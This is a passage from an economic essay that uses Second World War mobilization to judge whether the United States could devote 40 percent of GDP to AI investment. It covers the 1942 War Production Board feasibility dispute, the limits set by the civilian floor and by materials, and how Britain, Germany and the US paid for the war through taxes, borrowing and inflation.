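Because of these levies, Germany's military share of 70 percent in 1943 overstates how much of its own output went to the war. The figure divides war spending by German output, but Germans did not produce everything that the money bought. Hein Klemann, another contributor to Broadberry and Harrison's book, finds that Germany obtained less than 30 percent of its war expenditure from occupied countries. If the proportion in 1943 was close to 30 percent, Germany used about half of its own output for the war, which is not far above the American share. The 70 percent peak is therefore a poor guide to what a state can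 draw from its own people.

Germany also gained much less from plunder than might be expected from the size of the conquered economies, which together had been about twice as large as its own. French output fell by 45 percent between 1939 and 1943, so the third that Germany took came from a shrinking total. Germany got little from the poor farming regions in the east that it had gone to war to acquire. France supplied as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union, and more industrial materials.

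### Freeing 40 percent of American GDP today

The same identity works for AI, with AI capital spending replacing war spending. US GDP was about $31.1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025. Growth since then, as reported by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, brings it to roughly $33 trillion, slightly above the rounded $32 trillion used in the earlier comparisons. Forty percent of $33 trillion is $13.2 trillion.

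FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* puts consumer spending at $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, or 68 percent of GDP. Purchases by all levels of government account for about 17 percent, AI investment for about 2 percent and all other investment for about 16 percent. These shares add up to 103 percent because net imports supply the extra 3 percent.

Everything apart from consumption comes to about 35 percent of GDP, so a government could not reach 40 percent even by cancelling every other investment project and closing every school, court and army base. Consumption would have to fall unless output or imports rose.

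BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, or 6.9 million people, compared with around 17 percent before the war. Another 5.5 million people outside the labour force want a job, and 4.5 million part-time workers would rather work full time. To estimate how much output could rise, suppose that unemployment fell to 1.2 percent, about its 1944 level, that all 5.5 million found jobs and that the part-timers worked full time. That would add the equivalent of about 12 million workers, or 7 percent of current employment.

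A 7 percent rise in output is a generous estimate of what slack could provide. Many of the people outside the labour force are ill, caring for someone or studying, and they would probably produce less than the average worker. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force has also shrunk by a million over the past year, and quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who thinks the economy is at or very near full employment, with "few idle folks" left to put to work.

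The table below shows what other spending would have to be cut for AI to take 40 percent of GDP at different rates of growth. It assumes that investment outside AI falls from 16 percent of today's GDP to 3 percent, as private investment did in the war, and that civil government spending falls by nearly a quarter, which frees another 3 points. Any remaining shortfall comes out of consumption, and net imports do not change.

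| Rise in output | Extra AI spending needed | From growth | From other investment and civil government | From consumption | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0 | 16 | 22 | 32% |
| 7 percent | 41 | 7 | 16 | 18 | 26% |
| 20 percent | 46 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 15% |
| 59 percent, as in 1940–44 | 62 | 59 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

The middle four columns are in percentage points of today's GDP. The AI spending needed rises with growth because 40 percent of a larger economy is a larger sum.

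With no growth, consumption would fall by about $7 trillion a year, or some $21,000 a person. That is about twice the proportional cut that British consumers took in the war. It would leave consumption at 46 percent of GDP, close to the American share of 48 percent in 1944, but the American economy had just grown by more than half by then. The cut would take consumption per person back to roughly its level in the early 2000s, so the average person would not go hungry. It would be much worse for people who already spend most of their income on rent and food, unless the government shielded them.

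Growth of 20 percent would require using up all the slack and having everyone work about 12 percent longer, or 45 hours a week instead of 40. Americans in wartime factories worked about that much. More people and longer hours could not produce the growth in the last row. That would require output per hour to rise very fast, which some people expect from AI itself. A data centre, unlike a bomber, can add to civilian output while the race continues, and if it added enough, a state could keep raising its AI spending without taking anything from consumers. But a government would have to start spending before it knew whether the growth would come.

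The cut to investment is also harsher than it looks. In the third quarter of 2025, GDP exceeded net national product by about $5.1 trillion, or 16 percent of GDP (FRED, *Net national product*, A027RC1Q027SBEA). Nearly all of this gap is yearly depreciation of buildings, machines and software. If a country cut its investment outside AI to 3 percent of GDP, the rest of its capital would shrink by something like a tenth of GDP every year. The wartime United States sustained low private investment for about four years, partly because it had entered the war with idle factories. Software and computers wear out or become outdated faster than the railways and steel mills of the 1940s did.

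Imports are the most plausible way to limit the fall in consumption, and the United States already relies on them. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the AI investment in the third quarter went on imported goods, which the identity counts as resources from abroad. With no growth, a rise in net imports of another 10 percent of GDP would reduce the fall in consumption from 32 percent to 18 percent.

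That would take an extra $3.3 trillion of foreign goods every year, and foreigners would have to accept American debts or assets in return. Britain was a creditor in 1939 and had foreign investments to sell, while the United States now owes the rest of the world far more than it owns there. Its suppliers might also be competing in AI, or be allies who want the chips for their own data centres. In the 1940s the United States was the richest country in the alliance and supplied the others. If it is now the one short of resources, no other country is large enough to do the same for it.

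## What stopped the share from rising further

A government at war cannot take everything its country produces, because the economy needs a minimum of consumption, repair and civil government to keep working. This minimum, called the civilian floor, gives a simple way to calculate how high the military share can go.

### A simple ceiling

By the identity in the previous section, output plus net imports equals war spending plus everything else. War spending is at its largest when everything else is down at the floor. The most a country can spend on war is therefore its output, minus the floor, plus whatever it gets from abroad. Dividing by output gives the ceiling as a share:

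largest share = 1 − (civilian floor ÷ output) + (net resources from abroad ÷ output)

| Output | Civilian floor | Net resources from abroad | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| 150 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | 60 | 10 | 50% |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | 25% |
| 150 | 90 | 0 | 40% |

If the floor stays fixed, growth raises the ceiling a great deal, because every extra unit of output can go to the war. A shrinking economy lowers the ceiling. With a floor of 60 units, a fall in output from 100 to 80 cuts the ceiling from 40 to 25 percent and halves the amount available for war, from 40 units to 20.

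The last row qualifies the second, because growth does not raise the share if the floor rises in step with output. The floor is likely to rise somewhat, since people who work longer hours eat more, and busier machines and railways need more upkeep. It also depends on how long the war lasts and how much hardship a government is willing to impose on its people, so it is partly a political choice.

The formula also assumes that whatever civilians give up can be turned into weapons. Closing a hairdresser's frees a worker but no copper. If a country has 1,000 tons of copper, civilians need 400 and each aircraft takes 2, it can build at most 300 aircraft, however much money the air force has. The scarcest input therefore limits a war programme, and may keep spending well below the formula's ceiling.

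### The feasibility dispute of 1942

American officials argued over both kinds of limit in 1942. That January, the new War Production Board (WPB), the civilian agency in charge of the war economy, added up what the armed services and other war agencies wanted. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of wartime administration, their programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion, but the board thought only about $40 billion was feasible.

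The board had a small Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan, with Simon Kuznets in charge of its analysis. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record an estimate that Nathan presented at the first meeting, in February 1942. He expected national income to be about $125 billion in 1943, out of which the country could produce $60 billion of munitions and war construction. Military pay and subsistence would take another $10 billion. The total of $70 billion is 56 percent of national income, or about 45 percent of GNP if the two measures kept their 1940 ratio. That is close to the 42 percent of GNP that the United States reached.

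Kuznets followed in March with a longer study. A Hoover Institution review of *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the historian Jim Lacey's book on the dispute, describes his method. Kuznets first estimated how much GNP could grow and subtracted what civilians and civilian industry would need. Where he had to guess, he generally chose the assumption that left more for the war. He then checked the result against raw materials, machine tools and labour. For 1943 he expected shortages of copper, zinc, nickel and rubber, and an acute shortage of steel and aluminium once he allowed for essential civilian uses. For certain machine tools, industry would need more than two years to make what the programme required in 1942. The workers needed for weapons, farms, civilian industry and the armed forces added up to more than the country had.

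Money, materials and labour therefore all supported the same conclusion. The military disagreed, partly because it planned differently. According to HistoryNet, it started from the tanks, ships and landing craft it wanted, while the economists started from the steel, copper and rubber available to make them. The services wanted armed forces of 14 million and an invasion of Europe in 1943, and they calculated the equipment they needed from those goals.

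By early September Kuznets had prepared a new analysis, and the committee asked that the board formally consider it. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply services, replied that Kuznets's report should "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men". He argued that the data were unreliable and that Kuznets's estimates were too close to the targets to justify wholesale changes. He said he would rather trust the president, WPB chairman Donald Nelson and military men who knew production than a board of economists and statisticians.

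Somervell's point about the data was fair, since national accounting was new and nobody had used it to plan a war. But the shortages did not depend on the national accounts. The board's chief statistician, Stacy May, told the committee in October that the 1943 programme was 26 percent short of copper and 14 percent short of aluminium. By then Somervell had conceded that the 1942 targets would probably be met three months late.

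By October the 1943 target for munitions, new plants and war construction was $97 billion, of which $92 billion was stated requirements and the rest was left over from 1942. Kuznets proposed cutting it to $75 billion. If aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies kept their full $49 billion, everything else would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. Most of the cut would fall on the army's ground forces and on construction.

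These totals leave out pay. Adding the $10 billion that the committee had allowed for it in February gives $107 billion and $85 billion, or roughly 53 and 43 percent of the 1943 GDP of about $200 billion. The shares are approximate because the payroll was rising as the army grew. But they suggest that the services wanted about ten percentage points more of GDP than they got, which would support the case for a real ceiling.

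### What the government cut

On October 13 the board resolved that the programme "greatly exceeds in dollar value the productive capacity of the country". Nelson then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to choose which deliveries could wait until 1944. He protected the programmes that President Roosevelt had ordered, including aircraft, merchant ships, escort vessels and supplies for the Soviet Union.

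The army's supply programme for 1942 was at first about twice what industry delivered that year. It fell from $62 billion in February to $45 billion in April and $38 billion at the end of May. It rose to $40 billion in September, then fell to $31 billion in November, close to actual deliveries. Planners made much of this reduction because they accepted that the goods would not arrive.

In Lacey's account, the economists' findings also meant putting off the invasion of Europe until at least 1944. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had wanted to invade in 1943 and changed his mind reluctantly. Besides the limits on production, a shortage of shipping and the commitment of troops to North Africa also delayed the invasion.

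The economists' estimates were fairly accurate, though a little low. American industry exceeded the $40 billion estimate for 1942 by 10 percent. The WPB later put munitions, new plants and war construction in 1943 at about $80 billion, 6 percent above Kuznets's limit of $75 billion and 18 percent below the $97 billion target.

Excessive targets can reduce output. When procurement officers place orders with any factory that will take them, the factories order steel and machines for all of those orders, their suppliers try to expand too, and everyone runs short of something. During the summer and autumn of 1942, dozens of American production lines, and possibly hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort vessels. Germany had made the same mistake in the First World War. In 1917 its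 interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained of half-finished factories everywhere, without the coal or workers to run them.

### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

After cutting the total, the government still had to decide who would get the metal. It had relied on priority ratings, which required a manufacturer to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Officials gave their own contracts the top rating, and contractors passed it on to their suppliers. Soon nearly every order was rated A-1, and the government had to create higher ratings. A high rating put a firm's order ahead of others, but nobody had checked that there was enough metal to fill all the highly rated orders.

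The Controlled Materials Plan, which the WPB announced in November 1942, replaced the queue for metals with rationing. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how it worked. Seven agencies, including the army, the navy and the office for civilian supplies, told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency trimmed its programme to fit its allotment, then divided the metal among its main contractors, who passed part of their shares to subcontractors. Each share carried a number that worked like a ration coupon, and mills could fill orders that had one. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

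In the last quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel. The board expected the mills to make 15.4 million. It allotted about 85 percent of the request, which was more than the expected supply, perhaps to keep the mills under pressure.

The plan controlled only three metals, but they went into almost every weapon. An agency that had to use less steel had to build fewer tanks, so it also needed fewer engines and less rubber and labour. Rationing a few inputs could therefore limit the whole programme without a separate ration for every part. However, a ship could have all its steel and still be delayed by a shortage of valves.

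Many historians credit the plan with the rise in American munitions output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to explain that rise. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. They also find that agencies did not pass on all the metal they had been allotted, which would be odd if metal were still desperately scarce. They compare the mobilization to a gold rush because generous contracts drew firms and workers into war production.

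Their timing argument is convincing, and Nathan had made much the same point in October 1942, when he warned that the plan would have little effect on 1943 output. But planning may still have helped. The cuts made in late 1942, before the plan, may be one reason metal was easier to get by the following summer.

### Was 42 percent the American limit?

In early 1943 the United States was producing close to the most it could for the war at that time, but by the end of the year it no longer was. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944. All three then fell because the government was ordering less, although the mills could have made more. *Industrial Mobilization*, a military history, also concludes that output could have exceeded its late-1943 peak if the country had organized production better.

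The share was 42 percent in both 1943 and 1944, but for different reasons. In 1943 the military wanted more and could not get it. By 1944 the government had most of the weapons it needed.

Labour was still scarce. According to Independent Institute figures, 40 percent of the labour force was in the military or defence work in fiscal 1944, and unemployment was 1.3 percent. Any further increase would have had to draw workers mainly from civilian jobs, and the government was reluctant to cut those much further. In a year when factories built no new cars or refrigerators for civilians, Time reported Nelson as saying that the civilian economy had been cut about as deeply as it would be. His board was still arguing over whether to stop the cuts. Kuznets and Nathan had identified the need to protect living standards, and Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*,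 finds that this need shaped the American war economy to the end.

The American floor was therefore a standard of living that officials chose to defend, well above hunger. Britain's experience gives a rough idea of how much more the war could have taken with a lower floor. British non-war output fell by a third between 1939 and 1943, while American non-war output fell by 11 percent between 1940 and 1944. If the American cut had also been a third and total output had stayed the same, the war could have taken about 59 percent of output instead of 45 percent, at constant prices. That estimate is probably too high, because Britain made up for part of its cut with large imports, and the United States was supplying them. Still, the American share could have risen well above 45 percent before reaching a physical limit.

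Forecasters also misjudged how far output would grow. In *The National Product and Its Composition*, Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer (1942) estimated the economy's maximum wartime output. They started with 1941 GNP of $113.5 billion and expected about 3 million more people to be in work by 1943, with each extra million adding $5 billion of output. That gave about $128 billion, and they settled on a range of $125 billion to $130 billion, in 1940 dollars.

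Actual output in 1944 was about $154 billion, if one applies Mark Harrison's growth rate to the forecasters' 1940 GNP. Part of the gap came from the armed forces, whose pay counts as output and which grew far more than the forecasters had assumed. Civilians and civilian investment used about $85 billion of output in 1944, measured the same way. If that was the minimum they needed, the military share could have reached 35 percent of the forecast output of $130 billion, or 45 percent of $154 billion. Even an economist who estimated civilian needs correctly could therefore have set the limit ten points too low by underestimating economic growth.

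### Why richer economies did better

Basic needs take up a larger share of a poor country's output. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each person needs $1,500 worth of goods a year to stay alive and at work. A country that produces $2,000 per person can then spare a quarter of its output, and one that produces $6,000 can spare three quarters. One would therefore expect rich countries to mobilize more easily.

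Mark Harrison's *Why the Rich Won* (2004) tests this on fourteen cases from both world wars, measuring how much government or military spending rose as a share of GDP in a country's first full year of war. The share rose faster in richer countries. In Harrison's preferred estimate, doubling GDP per head adds about 19 percentage points to the first-year rise, after allowing for distance from the fighting and for the Soviet command economy.

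The result is suggestive, but it comes from very few cases. The estimate explains 82 percent of the variation, compared with 43 percent in a version that doesn't treat the Soviet Union separately. The Soviet Union was the only command economy in the sample, so treating it separately amounts to leaving it out. Wealth and distance are also hard to separate, because the United States, Canada and Australia were both rich and far from the front. In Harrison's analysis of how much each country's total output grew in wartime, wealth has no clear effect once he allows for distance.

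Richer countries did not reach higher peak shares in the Second World War. The United States, the richest of the six main powers, peaked at 42 percent, while Japan and the Soviet Union, the poorest, reached 76 and 61 percent. A rich country can outproduce its enemies with a smaller share, so it may never need to reach its limit. Wealth mattered more for mobilizing quickly and for keeping the economy working under attack.

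Harrison thinks the main weakness of poorer countries was peasant farming. Peasants ate some of the food they grew and sold the rest to buy cloth, tools and other factory goods. In wartime the factories switched to weapons, so peasants had little to buy and kept their food. Governments often made this worse by paying farmers low fixed prices. A country could have enough food in total while its towns went hungry. British and American farmers, by contrast, got higher prices and grew more.

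A government can spend only the output it can get hold of. Before the First World War, observers expected Russia to have an advantage because its peasants could feed themselves. But when war came, the army and the cities could not get most of that food.

### Italy, Japan, Germany and the Soviet Union

Italy's military share never went above 23 percent. Harrison's account of poorer economies fits the country's collapse, which came soon after the Allies began to attack it seriously in 1943. But low income cannot fully explain Italy's low peak, because Japan was poorer and its share was already 43 percent in 1943. The Italian state must also have been less able, or less willing, to take resources from its people.

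Japan's military share rose from 43 to 76 percent in a single year. A government can raise the share that fast if it stops protecting the minimum that civilians and industry need, but the increase cannot last if weapons workers are short of food and factories are short of materials. Japan's economy held up while the Allies were focused on Germany, but it disintegrated soon after they turned their full force on it in 1944.

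Germany lasted longer, spending more than half of its national output on the war in every year from 1941 to 1943 and probably in 1944. Occupied countries supplied a large part of this, and in the summer of 1944 Germany lost France, the largest contributor. German farming was also inefficient, and the conquered farmland in the east did not make up for it. Bombing and invasion then destroyed much of what remained, so the economy's collapse cannot be attributed to the burden of military spending alone.

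The Soviet Union is the main exception. Harrison thinks that, given its size and income, it should have been defeated in 1942. Instead its military share rose by 33 percentage points in the first full year of war, faster than that of any richer country. He attributes this largely to collective farms, which the state had imposed on the peasants before the war. They let Stalin's government feed the army and war workers first and leave the peasants the remainder. In the First World War, Russian peasants had fed themselves first and the cities had gone short.

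Collective farming gave the state access to food that peasants would otherwise have kept, and let it push rural consumption below what most governments would treat as a minimum, though it did not make the country richer. The Soviet Union equipped its soldiers about as heavily as countries with two or three times its income, but it still needed so many people to grow food that it could not put an unusually large part of its population into uniform.

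### A peak and a level that lasts

A government can postpone some of the spending in the civilian floor. A railway can run for a year or two without new track, and people can wear old coats. Suppose output is 100 and the floor is 60, of which 10 is repair and replacement. A government that postpones all of that work can spend 50 percent of output on the war for a while. Over many years it has to do the work, which lowers the ceiling to 40 percent.

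Crum and colleagues expected this problem in 1942. They thought the United States might reach its maximum output by the middle of 1943, but doubted it could stay there for long because workers would tire and machines would go without maintenance. They were too pessimistic about the timing, since output kept growing in 1944. The war ended before anyone could learn how long the country could have sustained that output.

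The United States kept its military share at about 42 percent for two years. Britain spent between 52 and 55 percent of its net output each year from 1941 to 1944. The Soviet Union spent 61 percent for two years and then 53 percent, with aid from its allies throughout. Japan spent 76 percent for one year. None of these countries has shown that a state can spend even 40 percent for a decade, which matters because nobody can say in advance how long an AI race would last.

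### Is the maximum 35 to 45 percent?

*What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Todd Harrison, 2026) estimates that an economy can support defence spending of at most about 35 to 45 percent of GDP. Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute and not the economic historian cited above, calls this a "rough empirical ceiling" that would vary with the country, the length of the war and foreign aid.

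His evidence comes from American wars and a database covering other countries in recent decades. The United States spent 13 percent of GDP on the Civil War, 16 percent on the First World War, 43 percent on the Second and 14 percent on the Korean War. Ukraine spent 37 percent in 2023, Eritrea 34 percent in 1999 and Israel 30 percent in 1975. He sets aside Kuwait's 117 percent in 1991, which seems to include payments to the United States for the Gulf War.

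He leaves out the other powers of the Second World War, although Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all have published peak shares above 45 percent. Mark Harrison writes that the main combatants in both world wars could devote more than half of their national income to the war. The Civil War and the Korean War are also weak evidence of a maximum, because the American share in the Second World War was about three times as high.

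Some of the conflict between the figures disappears when they are measured on the same basis. Britain's 55 percent is a share of net output. On that basis, the American peak was only 3 points lower, and it was equivalent to 42 percent of GNP. If the gap between net and gross output was similar in Britain, its peak was about 44 percent of GNP, just inside Todd Harrison's range. Excluding resources from abroad lowers Germany's share in 1943 from 70 to about 50 percent, and the Soviet Union's from 61 to about 51.

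The range is therefore a reasonable summary of what rich democracies have managed, though it rests on only two good cases, and one of them, the United States, could probably have gone higher. It is too low to be a physical maximum, because three of the six powers spent well over 45 percent of their national output on the military: Germany, which was plundering its neighbours; the Soviet Union, where people starved; and Japan, whose economy collapsed within about a year.

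## How governments paid for it

A government at war has to divert steel and labour from private buyers. It can tax those buyers, borrow from them, outbid them with newly created money, or use price controls and rationing to stop them from spending. The United States did all of these at once.

### How the United States split the bill

Hall and Sargent (2022), in *Three world wars*, estimated how much each source of money contributed. They took federal spending above its prewar level between Pearl Harbor and August 1945, and set it against the increases in taxes, debt and money over the same months. By this measure the war cost 118 percent of one year's GDP. The method starts from an identity:

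spending + interest = taxes + new debt + new money

New debt does not all show up as a higher debt ratio (government debt divided by GDP), because GDP is rising too:

new debt ÷ GDP ≈ rise in the debt ratio + (growth + inflation) × the previous debt ratio

If GDP rises by 10 percent, through either more output or higher prices, a government that owes 50 percent of GDP can borrow about another 5 percent of GDP without raising its debt-to-GDP ratio. The table gives the results, with the First World War and the pandemic for comparison.

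| Percent of the total cost | First World War | Second World War | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra taxes | 20.8 | 30.2 | 3.5 |
| Rise in the debt ratio | 74.3 | 46.0 | 67.0 |
| Borrowing offset by growth | 0.1 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Borrowing offset by inflation | 1.8 | 5.1 | 14.6 |
| New money | 6.9 | 10.1 | 18.5 |
| Other | −3.9 | 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Total cost, percent of one year's GDP | 37 | 118 | 27 |

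Borrowing, the sum of the three rows for debt, paid for about 59 percent of the Second World War, extra taxes for 30 percent and new money for 10 percent. Price controls have no row because they raise no money, but borrowing would have been much harder without them.

Debt held by the public, which leaves out what the government owes its own trust funds, rose from 44 percent of GDP in 1940 to 106 percent in 1946. This 62-point increase matches the wartime borrowing that Aschenbrenner cites.

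### Taxes

Before the war, only better-off Americans paid income tax. The Revenue Act of 1942 lowered the threshold for a single person to $500 a year, added a 5 percent "Victory tax" on most earnings, and raised the top rate to 88 percent. Nearly 40 million people paid income tax for the first time during the war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Financing, World War II*.

Tax was hard to collect because people paid each year's bill in the following year, when they might already have spent the money. From July 1943, employers withheld tax from wages instead. Congress cancelled most of one year's bill so that nobody had to pay two full years' tax at once. Withholding suited a war economy because it took the money before people could use it to bid for scarce goods.

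US companies paid an excess profits tax, which the Revenue Act of 1942 raised to 90 percent of profits above a normal level. A firm could base its normal level on its average profit in the late 1930s or on a set return on its capital. The government promised to refund a tenth of the tax after the war. In fiscal 1944, company taxes brought in about a third of federal revenue, and income tax on individuals brought in about 45 percent.

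Federal revenue rose from under 7 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to about 20 percent in 1944, but it covered only about 31 percent of federal outlays in fiscal 1943 and nearly half in 1944. President Roosevelt had hoped to pay for at least half of the war out of current income. Hall and Sargent's figure of 30 percent is lower than the 1943 and 1944 shares because it counts only the increase over prewar taxes.

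### Bonds and cheap money

The US Treasury sold bonds to much of the public. NC Anchor's *War Bonds* reports 85 million buyers and more than $180 billion in bond sales, with children buying stamps in small denominations. But banks, insurers and other companies bought much of the debt, and commercial banks held about $90 billion of it at the end of 1945.

Whether a government bond reduces private spending depends on who buys it. A household that buys a $100 bond has $100 less to spend. But a bank can pay for the bond by crediting the government with a new deposit, so nobody has to spend less, and there is $100 more in circulation once the government spends it.

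The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, encouraged this by holding interest rates down. In April 1942 it promised to buy Treasury bills (short-term government debt) at a fixed rate of 0.375 percent. It also kept the rate on the longest bonds at 2.5 percent. Federal Reserve History gives the typical peacetime rate on bills as 2 to 4 percent. However, Rockoff (2015), in *War and Inflation in the United States*, points out that rates had been very low for a decade because of the Depression, so the wartime rates looked normal to investors in 1941.

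Because investors trusted the Federal Reserve's promise not to let the price of long bonds fall, it needed to buy only 7 percent of the new debt. Most of its purchases were bills. Private investors had little reason to hold bills, since long bonds paid far more and the promise protected their price. Between 1944 and 1948, the Federal Reserve owned between 40 and 89 percent of all bills.

Rockoff finds the same pattern in America's major wars since the Revolution. The government raised money from each source until another dollar from it would lose more political support than a dollar from elsewhere. At some point it could not raise taxes further, and it could borrow more only at higher interest rates. Officials disliked high rates because they suggested weakness and it seemed unfair for lenders to profit from a war, so they created money instead, and prices rose.

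### Price controls and the delayed bill

In the Second World War, price caps and rationing held back much of the inflation until 1946. People earned more than they could spend, and at the peak they saved about a quarter of their after-tax income. Hall and Sargent note that savers had few alternatives to government debt because they could not invest abroad and there was little in the shops, and that neighbours expected them to buy bonds.

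Prices jumped when the government lifted the price caps. By 1951 a portfolio of Treasury securities was worth only 70 percent of its prewar value after inflation. President Truman told Congress that year that Americans had "paid in inflation for our failure to tax enough", and he financed the Korean War almost entirely from taxes.

Inflation and low interest rates also did much to shrink the war debt. *The US debt-to-GDP ratio since 1946* (Smith 2026) describes research by economists Julien Acalin and Laurence Ball on how the ratio fell from 106 percent in 1946 to 23 percent in 1974. Budget surpluses cut it by about 30 points, and capped interest rates and unexpected inflation cut it by about another 40. With growth alone, the debt would still have been 74 percent of GDP in 1974. Much of the borrowing in the table therefore ended up as a tax on savers.

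### Keynes's plan, and how Britain and Germany paid

The British economist John Maynard Keynes wanted better terms for savers. His pamphlet *How to Pay for the War* (1940) starts from the fact that war work raises people's earnings but not the supply of goods they can buy.

Suppose workers earned £80 before the war and spent it all on goods. War work raises their pay to £100, but the supply of goods for them to buy stays the same. If they try to spend it all, prices rise by a quarter and they get the same goods as before. The extra £20 goes to business owners, who lend it to the government and own the war debt afterwards. If the government instead puts £20 of the workers' pay into blocked savings accounts, the workers still get the same goods, but they own the £20.

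Keynes called this deferred pay. He wanted to spare people on low incomes, pay allowances for children and keep a basic ration of goods cheap. The government would release the savings after the war, preferably in the first slump, when extra spending would create jobs. A tax on wealth would cover the cost.

The Treasury used Keynes's method of calculation more than the remedy he proposed. It based the 1941 budget on an estimate of how far people's spending power exceeded the goods available. The budget raised the standard rate of income tax to 50 percent and treated part of the extra tax as a credit to be repaid after the war. These credits paid for only a small part of the war, and some people were not repaid until the 1970s.

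Britain relied mostly on ordinary taxes and loans. Taxes covered about half of government spending, and from 1940 the government taxed excess profits at 100 percent. The Treasury had banks lend to it at little more than 1 percent interest, and exchange controls kept savings in the country. Public debt still reached 270 percent of GDP after the war, according to the Cato Institute. It had fallen below 50 percent by the mid-1970s.

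Germany relied less on taxes, which covered roughly a third of its spending. It also held no public bond drives, partly because Germans remembered losing their savings after the First World War. The government froze prices and wages and rationed goods, so people left their pay in savings banks. It then borrowed that money from the banks, without depositors having decided to lend it. After the defeat there was so much money and so little to buy that people used cigarettes as money. The currency reform of 1948 left savers with about 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones.

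All three countries made their people save. The main difference was what those savings were worth after the war, which depended on who won and how much the government had taxed.

### When borrowing makes sense

Robert Barro's theory of tax smoothing, developed in 1979, is that a government should pay for a temporary emergency, such as a war, largely by borrowing, and repay the debt slowly to keep tax rates as steady as it can. Steady rates do less harm because taxes discourage work and investment, and the damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate.

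Suppose a government spends 20 percent of GDP in each of nine years of peace and 60 percent in one year of war, and the economic damage from taxation is proportional to the square of the tax rate. If the government taxes each year exactly what it spends, the damage over the decade is 9 × 20² + 60² = 7,200 units. If it borrows in the war year, it can tax 24 percent of GDP every year, ignoring interest, and the damage is 10 × 24² = 5,760 units, a fifth less.

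American policy broadly fits the theory. Hall and Sargent find that after both world wars spending fell while taxes stayed high, which gave the government years of surpluses. But the case for borrowing depends on the emergency being short. If the government had to spend 60 percent every year, borrowing would only postpone the tax increase and add interest to it. No one knows how long an AI race would last, so the theory does not clearly support borrowing for one.

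Rockoff cites an older objection by Adam Smith, who argued that borrowing hides the cost of a war from the public and so makes it easier to start and continue one.

### What pandemic borrowing shows

Between January 2020 and December 2021, the US government authorized more than $4.8 trillion in pandemic spending, or 21 percent of a year's GDP. Extra taxes covered only 3.5 percent of the total cost in Hall and Sargent's accounts, which also include private assets the Federal Reserve bought.

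How much of the rest was new money depends on whether bank reserves, the deposits that banks keep at the Federal Reserve, count as money or debt. The Federal Reserve has paid interest on reserves since 2008, so creating them is now much like short-term borrowing. The table counts them as debt. If they count as money instead, new money paid for 92 percent. For a government in an AI race, creating money would no longer be a free source of finance unless the central bank stopped paying interest on reserves.

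The pandemic showed that the United States could borrow heavily and very quickly, even though its total debt, including what it owes its own trust funds, was already 107 percent of GDP. But the Federal Reserve bought Treasury securities worth about half of the new debt. Relative to GDP, the whole pandemic response also cost less than a quarter of what the country spent on the Second World War.

Most pandemic spending went on transfers, such as $1,200 payments to individuals, unemployment benefits, and loans that small firms did not have to repay if they kept their staff. A transfer changes who can spend, but it doesn't use up labour or materials. A government building data centres would need chips, turbines and electricians, and would have to take most of them from other uses. The pandemic also left many people out of work, with unemployment at 14.8 percent in April 2020. Pandemic spending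 is therefore weak evidence of whether the government could divert 40 percent of output from an economy near full employment.

Kliesen and Wheelock (2023) note in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Inflation* that prices surged in the second year of the pandemic, as they often do in wars. By the summer of 2022 they were rising at about 9 percent a year. Disrupted supply was part of the cause, but a programme several times as large as pandemic spending, and using real resources, would almost certainly need higher taxes or price controls to contain inflation.

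### American finances now and in 1940

The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) provides most of the current figures below. The 1940 figures come from the government's historical budget tables.

| Percent of GDP | Fiscal 1940 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public | 44 | 100 |
| Deficit | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Federal revenue | 6.7 | 16.7 |
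| Federal spending | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Interest | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid | under 0.1 | about 11 |

The government thus starts with more than twice as much debt, and it is already borrowing heavily. *Why Is America Borrowing Like It's in a Crisis?* (Wolfers, 2026) calls the 2026 deficit the largest in American history outside a war or a recession. *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026) reports that October's deficit alone was $409 billion, $125 billion more than a year earlier.

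Ageing will make the federal government's finances worse. Spending on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, the main federal programmes for pensions and health care, rose by $217 billion in a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects federal debt to reach 120 percent of GDP in 2036. In *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, Auerbach and Gale (2026) project that it will reach 211 percent in 2056 if Congress extends temporary tax cuts and maintains government services.

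Cutting other programmes would not free much money. Interest and mandatory programmes make up 75 percent of the budget, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). Mandatory programmes are mostly pensions and health care, and they continue without a yearly vote. The remaining quarter of the budget, which includes the armed forces, is less than 6 percent of GDP.

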